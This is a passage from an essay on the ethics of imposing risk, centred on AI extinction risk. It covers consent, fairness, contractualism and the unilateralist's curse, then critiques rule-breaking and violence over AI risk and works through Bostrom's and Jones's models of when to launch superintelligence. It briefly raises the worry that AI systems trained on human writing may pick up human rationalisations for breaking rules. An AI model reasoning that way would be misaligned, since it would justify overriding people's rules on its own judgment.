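| Unfair distribution | Losses often hurt most where people have least. | Some people carry the danger and others take the gains |

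Roeser thinks that a single catastrophic risk can be morally worse than a chronic one with the same expected harm, because people can gradually make roads safer but may be unable to stop a nuclear meltdown once it begins. This is a good reason to fear catastrophes, but it concerns what happens afterwards, so a complete account of the outcomes would include it. That account would also include the wider effects of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which killed nobody at the time but transformed the American nuclear industry. Slovic and colleagues suggest that this was partly because people take accidents as signs of possible future trouble.

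The unfamiliarity of a risk should count as part of estimating its probability. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson points out that, for a non-expert, the chance that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the risk. Someone who distrusts a reassuring estimate for this reason is correcting for possible expert error and doesn't need a moral theory to justify doing so.

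Consent is harder to include in the total. Suppose a hundred climbers each accept a 1% chance of dying on a mountain, while a factory secretly exposes a hundred neighbours to the same risk and secretly provides benefits that make up for it. Each group can expect one death, and everyone gains as much as they risk. The neighbours still have a complaint that the climbers lack, because they never agreed to the risk. Roeser and Steinert (2023), in *Emotions, Risk, and Responsibility*, say that indignation can draw attention to such complaints, but a calm person can recognise this one too.

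### Between a total ban and a free hand

A rule against endangering others without their agreement would forbid driving, which endangers pedestrians who never agreed to it, and even lighting a stove in a block of flats. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, describes the difficulty for contract theories, which derive moral rules from an agreement among all members of society. If the agreement has to be actual, every person can veto any action that puts them at risk.

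Relying on the total has the opposite fault. Imagine a technology that would save 100 million lives, all in rich countries, but has a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people. On average, it would save 20 million more people than it would kill (100 million − 0.01 × 8 billion), so someone who counts only living people and ranks options by expected value should go ahead. If 1.2 billion people live in the rich countries, the other 6.8 billion face 68 million expected deaths for no benefit, and the calculation gives their objection no extra weight.

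Hansson (2003), in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, looks for a position between these two. He argues that better ways of adding up possible outcomes won't solve the problem. He starts instead from a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk, one that holds unless something overrides it. On his account, others may override it if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.

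Driving is an example of such an exchange of risks. At 1970s American accident rates, someone who made 40,000 car trips over 50 years had about a 1% chance of dying in one. Each driver endangers others and accepts a similar danger from them, and in return they can all travel. People who never drive still benefit from deliveries and ambulances. The exchange becomes unfair if one group does most of the driving while another lives beside the motorway and benefits little from it, even if the number of deaths stays the same.

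Hansson's test explains why ordinary life is permissible without judging every risk solely by total benefits and harms. Its weakness is that the result depends on what counts as a "system". A farmer who gains nothing from AI may have gained a great deal from vaccines and fertiliser. If all technology counts as one system, almost any single risk can pass because the benefits of other technologies count in its favour. The test works only if the person applying it first says which risks and benefits belong together, and can defend that choice to the people it leaves worst off.

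### Complaints before and after the risk resolves

Another approach is contractualism. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Contractualists usually compare objections one person at a time rather than adding them up, so a million small objections don't outweigh one large one. They disagree about whether to assess an objection before or after anyone knows who was unlucky.

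Suppose a change to a city's water supply would spare each of its million residents a week of illness but give each a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal reaction.

Before the change, the bargain looks good to everyone, and nobody has a serious complaint. Going by the figures for driving, a one-in-a-million chance of death is about the risk of three or four car trips, and most people would accept that to avoid a week in bed.

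The expected number of deaths in the city is then one. If the reactions are independent, the chance that at least one person dies is about 63%. A resident who dies has lost her life so that each of the others could avoid a week's illness. If the city had left the water alone, none of the others would have had nearly as strong a complaint as she does.

Sophia Reibetanz argued in 1998 for taking the later point of view. If we know that a policy will kill someone, she thought, not knowing who it will be doesn't weaken that person's complaint. But this seems to forbid air travel and most large building projects, since they too will kill somebody for the sake of smaller benefits to many.

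Johann Frick defended the earlier point of view in 2015. It allows those projects, but on its own it also seems to allow a lottery in which a city kills one randomly chosen resident in a million and uses the organs to save five others. Before the draw, the lottery raises everyone's chance of survival. Frick answers that each stage of a plan must be justifiable to each person given what people know at that stage. Once the draw has picked someone, nobody can justify the killing to that person. The water case involves no such step, because the city never learns whom it is about to kill.

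Frick's version gives more believable answers in both cases, though it depends heavily on when people learn things. If a cheap test could identify the resident who will react badly, the city would have to stop or find a way to protect her. Without the test, the city may go ahead, even though the same resident dies. A city that skipped the test so that it could go ahead would be behaving badly, so the view also needs a rule against choosing not to find out.

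### If everyone shares the loss

For extinction, the timing of the complaint makes much less difference. In the water case, each resident's chance of dying is one in a million, while the chance that somebody dies is 63%. If a technology has a 1% chance of killing everyone and otherwise kills nobody, each person's chance of dying and the chance that anyone dies are both 1%, so nobody can point to a victim who is almost certain to exist.

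Comparing people's gains and losses one person at a time can be more permissive than adding them up. Suppose the technology would raise a dying patient's chance of survival by 80 percentage points, even after allowing for the risk of extinction. The patient would lose 80 points if others forbid the technology, whereas each healthy person would lose one point if they allow it. The patient has the strongest individual complaint, so a strict contractualist seems to side with one patient against eight billion people. Adding up the gains and losses favors forbidding the technology, because the expected loss of 80 million lives far exceeds the expected gain of 0.8.

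A contractualist can reply that people have a stronger complaint when others endanger them than when others fail to rescue them. That may be right, but the complaint would have to be strong enough to offset an 80-to-1 difference. A rule that never adds up losses is poorly suited to judging extinction, and concern for individuals should supplement the total here, not replace it.

Hansson's test is more useful because the benefits can be unequal even when everyone faces the same loss. In the example of the rich countries, the technology fails the test because 6.8 billion people get a 1% chance of death and nothing in return. If the same 100 million lives saved were spread evenly across the world, each person would have a 1.25% chance of being among the saved and a 1% chance of dying with everyone else. Everyone could then expect to gain, even though the total is the same.

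Drivers can accept risks from each other in exchange for being allowed to drive, but we can't safely give everyone permission to run a 1% risk of extinction. If a hundred companies each ran such a risk once, humanity's chance of surviving all of them would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The permission is worth having only if very few people have it, so those few need some justification besides reciprocity.

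In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) worry that talk of extinction draws attention away from sharing AI's risks and benefits fairly. They also see a conflict of interest when companies that profit from AI provide the ethical guidance. They cite a 2019 review of 84 sets of AI ethics principles, which found none from Africa or South America. The review covered published guidelines, not decisions to release models, so it is only indirect evidence about who is consulted about those decisions. But the example above suggests that fairness and extinction are more closely connected than Jecker and colleagues imply, because who shares the benefits affects whether a risk of extinction is acceptable.

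### Asking eight billion people

The taxi driver could ask his passengers before jumping the bridge. Häggström thinks it plausible at first sight that Sam Altman would likewise need each person's informed consent before risking their life, but he admits that this idea, which comes from medicine, doesn't transfer easily. If everyone affected by a project could veto it, nearly all large projects would stop, including the kind that made the world richer. Anything weaker than a veto would expose some people to risk without their agreement, and Hansson thinks it would be wrong to call that informed consent.

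Häggström concludes that individual consent is the wrong standard for engineering on this scale, but he thinks the companies still need democratically legitimate consent from the population as a whole. Even if AI kills nobody, he expects it to upset every part of the labour market and transform society. Such consent would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it, and in August 2025 he saw neither condition being met.

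His argument about the labour market matters because it doesn't depend on his high estimate of the danger. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 0.1% can accept that companies shouldn't remake everyone's working life on their own authority.

Collective consent has its own problems. Elections are national, and an American vote would leave out about 96% of the people at risk. Children can't vote, although they have the most years to lose. A majority that accepts the risk also accepts it for everyone who voted against it. It is fair to expect people who lose an ordinary vote to accept the result partly because they can usually campaign to reverse it, but nobody can reverse an extinction. These problems are a reason to demand broad international agreement and more than a bare majority before anyone runs such a risk.

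A patient who dies because a country voted for delay didn't consent to the delay either. That lack of consent can be set aside if consent matters only when one person endangers another. But if people should have a say in whatever decides whether they live, the patient's objection counts too. Consent then doesn't automatically favor caution, and voters have to choose between two dangers.

### What consequentialists can reply

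A consequentialist can accept much of this and treat unfairness as part of what makes an outcome bad. If two patients need the same kidney, one will live whether the doctor tosses a coin or picks a favourite. A consequentialist who cares about fairness can say that the coin toss leads to a better outcome because the patient who dies had an equal chance. Similarly, being put in danger without being asked could count as a harm, even to people who are not hurt.

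This reply leaves open how much weight the harm should have. The technology that saves 100 million lives would also cause 80 million expected deaths. If the lack of consent makes each expected death count 50% more, the loss is equivalent to 120 million deaths and the technology fails. If each counts only 10% more, the loss is equivalent to 88 million and the technology passes. The weight isn't part of consequentialism, so a consequentialist has to choose it by consulting the same intuitions as everyone else.

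The reply also treats unfairness as something to minimise, whoever causes it. Suppose that by running a 1% risk of killing everyone, a company would prevent a rival from running a 2% risk. It would then reduce the total unfair danger. Some AI developers defend themselves in roughly this way, saying that someone more reckless would otherwise build the technology first. If they are right about the rival, the argument is a serious one. But people who never agreed to the 1% risk may still feel that this company has wronged them, and adding up unfairness can't explain why their complaint is against this company in particular.

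Another reply is that consent rules lead to better outcomes. People who must ask permission have to disclose what they know, and those in danger often notice problems that the risk-taker would like to overlook. Consent rules also correct for the risk-taker's bias, even when the risk is extinction and he would die with everyone else. The head of an AI company might accept a 1% chance of his own death in return for a fortune and a place in history, but that doesn't make the gamble good for other people, because a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths.

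This is the stronger reply in practice, since it recommends asking people even when the risk-taker is sure that his calculations are correct. It is less convincing for an imaginary leader so wise and impartial that consulting others could not improve his decisions. The rule would then bring no benefit, yet most people would still object to his secretly gambling with their lives. A consequentialist can answer that people learned this reaction from leaders who were neither wise nor impartial, but that might explain the reaction without justifying the leader. Since nobody can reliably identify a wise and impartial leader, the disagreement should seldom change what a judge says about a real company.

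### When the total is enough

A judge can often leave consent and distribution aside. These questions help to show when.

- Is anyone imposing the risk? If a government is choosing between two ways to deflect an asteroid, and neither creates new dangers, it can simply compare how many lives each would save.
- Did the people in danger agree, knowing the odds and free to refuse? For the climbers, the total leaves out little of moral importance. Using a company's chatbot doesn't count as agreeing to a risk of extinction.
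- Does every group gain more than it risks? The average can hide a group that gains nothing, so work out the answer for whoever does worst. If the gains could be shared more evenly, ask why they aren't.
- Could everyone else have the same permission? If not, the risk-taker needs a reason why he in particular should have it.
- Who made the estimate, and what do they gain if others accept it? A total that passes only on the risk-taker's own figures isn't ready to settle the matter.
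- Would a reasonable weight for unfairness change the answer? Try raising the expected loss by a tenth, then by half, then doubling it. If the decision stays the same, the total is enough for this choice, even if some people still have a complaint about how it was made.

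## Acting on the result when it recommends breaking a rule

Lowering the chance of human extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average, even if only people alive today count. Suppose a researcher could do this by faking a safety test result that would persuade a government to ban a dangerous technology. If the fraud harms fewer people than it saves, anyone who ranks options by expected value should tell her to go ahead. The same reasoning would also justify robbing a bank to pay for the work, or killing someone who tried to stop it.

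Many consequentialists reject plans like these without giving up the view that only consequences matter.

### The standard and the procedure

A standard of rightness defines what makes an act right, while a decision procedure is the method someone uses to choose. A consequentialist who accepts outcomes as the standard does not have to calculate them before every act, because calculating has consequences too. For example, a driver who worked out at every red light whether stopping would do more good than driving on would sometimes save time but eventually kill someone.

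Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that universal happiness could be the ultimate standard even if people shouldn't always aim at it, since they may produce more of it by acting from other motives. In 1981, R. M. Hare imagined an "archangel" with superhuman knowledge and no bias, who could calculate every case, and a "prole" with neither advantage, who should rely on simple principles. Hare thought everyone is partly both, and that people should choose their principles in calm moments and stick to them under pressure. Peter Railton added in 1984 that a good consequentialist might have commitments, such as to his wife, that he wouldn't drop every time a calculation went against them. He would sometimes miss the best available act but might still do more good over his life.

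Following a rule can produce better results than calculating what is best in each case. Suppose, using invented figures, that breaking a certain rule would be best in 100 out of 10,000 cases. A careful person recognises 90 of the 100, but she also wrongly favours breaking the rule in 990, or a tenth, of the other 9,900. If she acts on her judgement, only 90 of her 1,080 breaches, or one in 12, are justified. Unless a justified breach does more than 11 times as much good as a mistaken one does harm, she would do better never to break the rule.

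The risk of extinction doesn't always overturn this result, because a mistaken breach might kill billions of people just as a justified one might save them. If someone exposed the researcher's faked test, governments might stop believing honest warnings, and the risk could rise. Where a mistake can raise the risk of extinction about as much as a success can lower it, the size of the loss doesn't favour breaking the rule, and her error rate still matters.

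Sidgwick noticed that separating the standard for judging actions from the procedure for choosing them could lead a utilitarian to conclude that it is right to do something in secret that it would be wrong to recommend openly. Bernard Williams called this "Government House utilitarianism", after the colonial officials who ruled by one morality and taught their subjects another. Anyone who expects other people to follow rules but decides her own actions by calculating outcomes is claiming to be something like Hare's archangel, a being with superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses.

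### Mistakes in one's own favour

People have a particular reason to doubt that claim when they make it about themselves. *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (Yudkowsky, 2008) argues that humans evolved to believe sincerely that they are serving the group while they serve themselves. A revolutionary thinks he would rule better than the corrupt people in power, but becomes corrupt too after he replaces them. Yudkowsky calls this running on "corrupted hardware". The bias affects what seems true to the revolutionary, so he can't remove it by asking himself again whether taking power would help. Yudkowsky therefore proposes a rule that sounds contradictory: people who care about their group should never seize power by cheating, even when the group would benefit.

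He regards this as consequentialism applied to a person's own thinking. If people who reason that the end justifies the means usually cause terrible outcomes, they have a consequentialist reason to stop reasoning that way. The rule also depends on the direction of the bias. Beings who overestimated how much their own gains harmed others would need the opposite rule, he says, or they would refuse to breathe for fear of using someone else's oxygen.

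Yudkowsky makes an exception for a well-designed AI system. He thinks power would not corrupt it, and that it could rightly kill one person to save five if it had no better option. That exception is harder to rely on now that companies train AI systems on human writing, from which the systems may learn human rationalisations.

His essay relies on an evolutionary story and an appeal to history, with no measurements, so it doesn't show how strong the bias is. A milder version of the claim needs less evidence. *Managing risks while trying to do good* points out that sincere altruists also want status, and that people often award it for good intentions before seeing the results. Friends may admire someone for a drastic plan to save humanity long before anyone knows whether it worked.

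All this counts most against a rule-breaker who stands to gain power, money or admiration, and less against someone who expects to lose her career or go to prison. But even selfless, unbiased people can go wrong in another way.

### Ten people who could each act alone

Suppose ten laboratories independently make the same discovery, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging that it should publish. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 40%. For N people who each have a probability p of making the mistake, the chance that at least one makes it is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

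Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). It resembles the optimizer's curse, in which the highest of several estimates tends to be too high. Here the person with the highest estimate decides for everybody. The curse also affects people who can block something. An activist who could wreck a useful project is in the same position as a company that could launch a harmful one, because each can act on a mistake nobody else shares.

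Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could produce a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. At first he vowed to tell nobody. After war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb, and he told his colleagues. According to Bostrom et al., this started the British bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

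People in this position should first share their evidence. If they can't, each can ask how large she would estimate the benefit to be if she learned that everyone else able to act had decided against it. In one of the paper's models, the typical error in an estimate is 1 unit. With two people able to act, each should go ahead only if she estimates the benefit at more than 0.54 units. With four, the threshold rises to 1 unit.

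Another remedy is to keep one's own opinion but let the group decide, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". If the ten laboratories followed a majority vote, at least six would have to make the mistake, and the chance of that is about 3 in a million. This figure holds only if their errors are independent. If all ten relied on the same flawed report, they might all be wrong together, and voting would not help. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until they met and agreed on guidelines in 1975.

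Deferring to others can do harm too. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues admit that history may not favour their principle, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this point to argue against them. They reply that people may remember the unilateral acts that went well and forget the others, and that Ellsberg might have won a vote that included outsiders. His leak also differs from releasing a virus because it gave the public information and let them decide what to do about the war, while releasing a virus leaves nobody else a decision to make.

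### What effective altruists learned from FTX

Effective altruists try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. In September 2022, one of the movement's main funders warned in *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* (Karnofsky, 2022) that maximising one thing means sacrificing everything else to it, which is a terrible idea for anyone who isn't sure they've picked the right thing. Effective altruists weren't sure, since some thought a larger future population would be better and others thought it would be worse.

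Karnofsky also found it unclear whether utilitarianism recommends keeping promises and telling the truth when a lie would raise more money. Even if 80% of utilitarian effective altruists thought it supported integrity, the other 20% could make the community unusually dishonest, which would make honesty work less well for everyone else.

A utilitarian might answer that a competent maximiser will be honest if dishonesty has bad results. Karnofsky replied that spreading a goal widely can be bad for the goal, because many people will pursue it badly. He also thinks honesty is good partly for its own sake. However, he was fairly reassuring about the movement, since most of its members behaved much more moderately than they wrote. One commenter thought that people were mostly under pressure to be moderate anyway, because they want to be liked and to live normal lives.

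Two months later, Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange FTX collapsed with billions of dollars of its customers' money missing. Bankman-Fried, who had been willing to discuss playing double or nothing with the world, was one of effective altruism's largest donors. Caroline Ellison, who ran his trading firm, testified at his trial that he thought utilitarian justifications for rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" didn't work. Nobody can be sure whether that belief led him to commit fraud or only gave him an excuse.

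Within days, a widely read post on the Effective Altruism Forum said that fraud in the service of effective altruism was unacceptable, and several posts about the collapse linked to Yudkowsky's 2008 essay. Karnofsky became more worried about maximising and said he would now write his reassuring passage quite differently.

A consequentialist can draw the same lesson from the results. The fraud hurt depositors and left the causes Bankman-Fried supported with less money and a worse reputation. But the money was not his to use, as the judge pointed out, and that would have been true even if his bets had paid off and he had returned it before anyone noticed.

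### Acts that some people will not consider

Williams thought that moral theories built on outcomes leave something out even when they reach the right answer. In his best-known example, published in 1973, a traveller called Jim arrives in a town where soldiers are about to shoot 20 prisoners. Their captain offers to free the other 19 if Jim shoots one. Williams thought Jim should probably accept, but he objected to utilitarians treating the answer as obvious, as though it made no difference that Jim would be the one who killed.

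Williams also argued that a decent person may refuse even to treat some monstrous acts as options, and may think it insane to expect moral reasoning to identify the best of them. He complained that a consequentialist would have something to say even about the difference between massacring seven million people and massacring seven million and one.

Yudkowsky's rule and a constraint held for its own sake usually forbid the same acts. They would differ if someone could know that she was unbiased and had calculated correctly. Yudkowsky's reason for the rule would then disappear, but a person who held the constraint for its own sake would still refuse. Nobody judging a real risk of extinction can know this, but the difference still matters in practice. A person who keeps a rule only to guard against error may give it up when a clever argument persuades her that her case is an exception, while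 someone who won't consider the act is much harder to persuade. So even a consequentialist has some reason to want people to hold a few constraints for their own sake.

Refusing to break a rule can also be disastrous. If killing one innocent person really were the only way to prevent human extinction, an absolute rule against killing innocent people would still forbid it, and everyone would die, including that person.

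### When the stakes are high enough

Threshold deontologists, such as the legal philosopher Michael Moore, avoid this conclusion. They hold that a constraint applies even when breaking it would lead to a better outcome, until the consequences of keeping it become bad enough. On this view, a person must not kill one to save five, but perhaps may kill one to save a million.

Larry Alexander objects that any such line is arbitrary. If it falls at 1,000 lives, killing one person to save 999 is wrong, but killing one to save 1,000 is allowed. This does not defeat the idea of a line, because many useful distinctions have no sharp boundary. Uncertainty is a more serious problem. Suppose the line is a million lives. If expected lives count, an act that lowered the chance of all eight billion people dying by 0.0125 percentage points would reach it, and the constraint would hardly restrain anyone working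 to prevent extinction. If the person must instead be nearly certain that a million people will otherwise die and that her act will save them, hardly any act to prevent extinction qualifies today. The second version better fits the idea of a constraint that gives way only in an emergency.

Governments face the same question when they consider restricting everyone's freedom. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Bostrom compared inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. One day somebody might draw a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asked what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear weapon from simple materials. Suppose one person in a million, or 8,000 people worldwide, wanted to use such a weapon, and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding in a given year. By the formula for the unilateralist's curse, the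 chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.9999⁸⁰⁰⁰, or about 55% a year.

Asking people to defer to a vote would not help here, since those who want destruction would ignore it. Bostrom considered a drastic alternative in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, which computers monitor for dangerous activity. He presented it as a possibility to examine and discussed how a tyrant might abuse it. A calculation that favours surveillance has to include that danger. If surveillance lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point but created a 2% chance of a permanent dictatorship half as bad as extinction, the expected benefit and harm would cancel out.

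Yudkowsky (2026) argues in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that a ban on superintelligent AI would not need a worldwide tyranny, since countries slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without one. He proposes that governments gather the expensive chips used for large AI systems in a few data centres under international supervision, using force as a last resort. His comparison with nuclear weapons is reasonable as long as dangerous AI requires large amounts of scarce hardware. If it could run on ordinary computers, it would be much closer to Bostrom's black ball.

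### Unlawful acts over AI risk

In April 2026, police arrested a man on suspicion of attacking Sam Altman's home with an incendiary device. Nobody was hurt. Duffy (2026) reports in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* that, according to an FBI complaint, the man was carrying a document that discussed killing Altman and the risk AI poses to humanity. His lawyer said that he had been in a mental health crisis and that prosecutors had overcharged him.

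Groups that warn about AI condemned the attack at once. The head of the Future of Life Institute called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026). PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) explains that the suspect had posted 34 messages on the group's public forum but had no role in the organisation, which banned him after the attack. Stop AI, a group that wants a permanent ban on the technology, said he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and had stopped posting when told it would. OpenAI called for democratic debate without violence. In an interview, its policy chief criticised some warnings about AI as irresponsible. A colleague publicly objected to lumping all critics together, though he softened his objection after reading the full interview. By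 July, violent threats against AI companies were rising, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (2026).

Yudkowsky argues that such attacks could not prevent extinction, because other companies and researchers would carry on and the public would turn against the cause. He compares the attacker to a parent who kills puppies because his child has cancer, which won't cure the child however desperate the parent is. Some readers disputed his further claim that nonviolent movements succeed more often, and pointed to successful armed revolutions. Another reader, who had reviewed studies of protests, was 80% confident that violent ones don't work and 90% confident that peaceful ones do. Whoever is right, there are other reasons not to attack people. The attacker would be trusting his own judgement when almost everyone who shares his fears rejects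 it, and he would be violating his victim's rights.

A nonviolent protest is a harder case. In February 2025, members of Stop AI chained the front doors of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down outside. One protester, a retired teacher, argued in her defence that the blockade was necessary to prevent a greater harm, and the AI researcher Stuart Russell testified for her (NDTV, *First AI Protester Sent To Jail*). The jury rejected that defence and convicted her. CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* (2026) quotes the district attorney's view that the jury had rejected endangering public safety "as a means to an end". According to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*, the judge dismissed one of the four charges on free-speech grounds and sentenced her to two weeks in jail.

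She broke the law openly, others could undo her act by cutting a chain, and she accepted the punishment. The courts could judge her claim that breaking the law was necessary. The researcher who fakes a safety test avoids that check, because her plan works only if nobody finds out.

### Revulsion as a reason to stop

If the researcher feels sick at the thought of faking the test, the feeling gives her a reason to stop and ask other people before she acts, though it doesn't prove that faking the test would be wrong. Asking them usually takes little effort and protects against both her own bias and the unilateralist's curse.

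The feeling can mislead her in either direction. People once recoiled from vaccination and organ transplants. Someone can also do great harm without feeling any revulsion. Moving customers' money between accounts doesn't feel like robbing them, and a person who has told many small lies for a cause may feel nothing about a large one. She should therefore also stop whenever a plan requires her to deceive, steal from or injure someone, even if she feels calm.

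Revulsion at what other people are doing should be treated differently. Someone horrified by an AI company may feel that the horror justifies attacking it, but that feeling can't replace a second opinion. The horror is a reason to report the company, protest or campaign for a law, all of which let others judge the case too.

Friends in the same movement may share her mistakes, so she should also consult someone who doubts the danger and someone who can speak for the people she might harm. If she would rather tell nobody because they would try to stop her, she can guess that they would vote against her plan. A whistleblower may have good reason to hide her plans from her employer, but she can usually talk to a lawyer or a regulator first.

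## A worked case: whether to build superintelligence soon or delay it

Häggström recalls that in 2013 Nick Bostrom claimed that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least 100 million lives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculated that people alive today could gain by accepting a large risk of extinction to get superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. He was still not confident that it would be safe, but his 2026 calculation includes only people alive now, whereas his 2013 claim implies about 10¹⁶ future lives.

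### Forty years or fourteen hundred

The average person alive today has roughly 40 years left, because global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would lead to medicine that keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, whose chance of dying in a given year is about 0.07%. Someone whose yearly risk stayed at that level would live about 1,400 more years on average (1/0.0007).

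Suppose a launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once. It raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If success raised the remaining 40 years only to 60, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

The general formula allows for better health and happiness as well as longer life. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of death without superintelligence and m₁ the chance after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. An immediate launch is then better than never launching if

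x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

If life after success were twice as good as life now, the limit in the 60-year case would rise from 33% to 67%.

Some readers of the paper doubted that everyone would get the new medicine. If half of humanity did not get it, the average would be 720 years, and the limit would fall only from 97% to 94%. In the 60-year case, the average would be 50 years, and the limit would fall from 33% to 20%. The very high limit therefore depends mostly on the belief that success would add centuries to many people's lives.

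### What a delay has to buy

Rather than launch now or never, most people would wait until the technology is safer. Bostrom adds this option by assuming that the risk falls by a fixed fraction each year as research continues. If it falls by a tenth each year, a risk of 20% drops to 18% after one year and 16.2% after two.

Waiting gives people a better chance of surviving the launch, but some of them die before it happens. In his model, everyone has a 2.5% chance of dying each year. If a year's wait cuts the launch risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, the chance of surviving the launch rises by two percentage points. But the 2.5% of people who die that year each lose the 80% chance of a long life that an immediate launch would have given them. That loss is about 0.8 × 2.5%, or two points, so at this level of risk the gain and loss are nearly equal.

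The exact rule is to launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

where r is the rate of safety progress, written as a continuous rate (0.105 for progress of 10% a year). The table applies this rule to two starting risks.

| Safety progress per year | Launch once the risk is down to | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | 14 years |
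| 5% | 32% | none | 18 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 14 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 4.6 years |

In this model, long delays make sense only if the risk starts high and research lowers it at a moderate pace. If research lowers the risk very quickly, a short delay is enough. If research makes almost no difference, people die during the delay and the launch is barely safer. When the starting risk is extremely high and research achieves nothing, the best choice is never to launch.

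The short delays in the table depend heavily on the 2.5% death rate, which is too high for the next few years. Bostrom himself says that 170,000 people die each day, which is 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the world's population. His model assumes that a child is as likely to die next year as a person of 90. With the actual death rate and safety progress of 10% a year, the same rule leads to a launch when the risk falls to about 6%, instead of 19%. If the risk starts at 20%, the wait grows from eight months to about 11 years, or slightly less because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. The 97% limit doesn't change, since it depends only on average years of life.

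### Impatience, better lives and caution

Many economists give a benefit less weight the later it comes. With a discount rate of 3% a year, 1,400 years of expected life are worth about 33 years now, and 40 years are worth about 18. The highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching then falls from 97% to 44%. Discounting also lengthens the best delay, because the distant centuries that a launch might bring count for little. With a starting risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, the best delay rises from eight months to 2.6 years.

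If life after success is also twice as good as life now, the best choice in the same case is to launch at once. Even a life a thousand times better would add little, because people still have to survive the launch to enjoy it. However good life afterwards is, the rule forbids a launch in this case while the risk is above about 34%.

People also tend to value the first extra decades of life more than the last. As Bostrom notes, few would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. When he adjusts for this using a figure from health economics, the best delays get longer, but not dramatically.

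### Building quickly and pausing late

Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety improves at a steady pace. He expects researchers to learn fastest just after they have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can experiment on it directly and use it to help them. He therefore often finds it best to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deployment.

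During the pause, developers could also test the system. In one version of the model, a system with an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe fails each test 80% of the time, and a system with a 10% chance fails 10% of the time. The safer system is about 91 times as likely as the riskier one to pass three tests in a row ((0.9/0.2)³), but only 1.4 times as likely as a system with a 20% risk. Such tests can reveal a terrible system but can't reliably distinguish a fairly risky system from one that is twice as dangerous. They are also useless if the company would launch regardless of the results.

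Bostrom lists many ways in which a pause could go wrong, and he doesn't conclude that governments should follow his figures. A pause might come too early and discredit later warnings, drive the work into secret military projects, or last forever because each generation in charge prefers to wait. If computer hardware kept improving in the meantime, AI could advance explosively once the pause ended. He finds a pause least risky when the leading company uses up some of its lead by pausing, since the pause then ends by itself. However, he says no company now leads by more than a few months.

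### Income and safety spending

The economist Charles Jones found a similar trade-off using income instead of lifespan. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), he considers AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of extinction each year. People at first value a year of life at six times their annual consumption. Running the AI for another year is worth the risk until they value a year of life at ten times their annual consumption, when a 1% risk of losing it cancels out the 10% gain.

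How soon they reach that point depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. If an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone whose consumption has doubled, they should run the AI for 40 years. They would face a one-in-three risk of extinction and, if they survived, end up 55 times richer. If the extra dollar is worth only a quarter as much, they should stop after four or five years, with a total risk of about 4%. Two people who agree on the growth and the danger can therefore differ by 35 years because one cares less about becoming very rich. Jones also found that people should accept much more risk if AI lowers death rates, because extra years of life don't lose their value as extra consumption does.

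Jones asked in 2025 how much to spend on making AI safer. American officials typically value preventing one death at about $10 million or more. Removing a 1% risk of death is then worth at least $100,000 per person, more than the country's yearly output per person. Spread over 20 years, that amount would justify spending 5% of national income a year if the money removed the risk. For comparison, he estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of its income to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3% from Covid-19. Since nobody knows how well safety spending would work, he also built a model that allows for wasted money. In many versions of the model, spending at least 1% of national income a year was worthwhile, even when giving no weight to future generations.

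Someone who counts only existing people and wants AI soon still has a strong reason to fund safety research. In Bostrom's model, raising the rate of safety progress from 10% to 50% a year cuts the risk at launch from 19% to 3.4% and adds only about two years to the wait.

### The same delay with future people included

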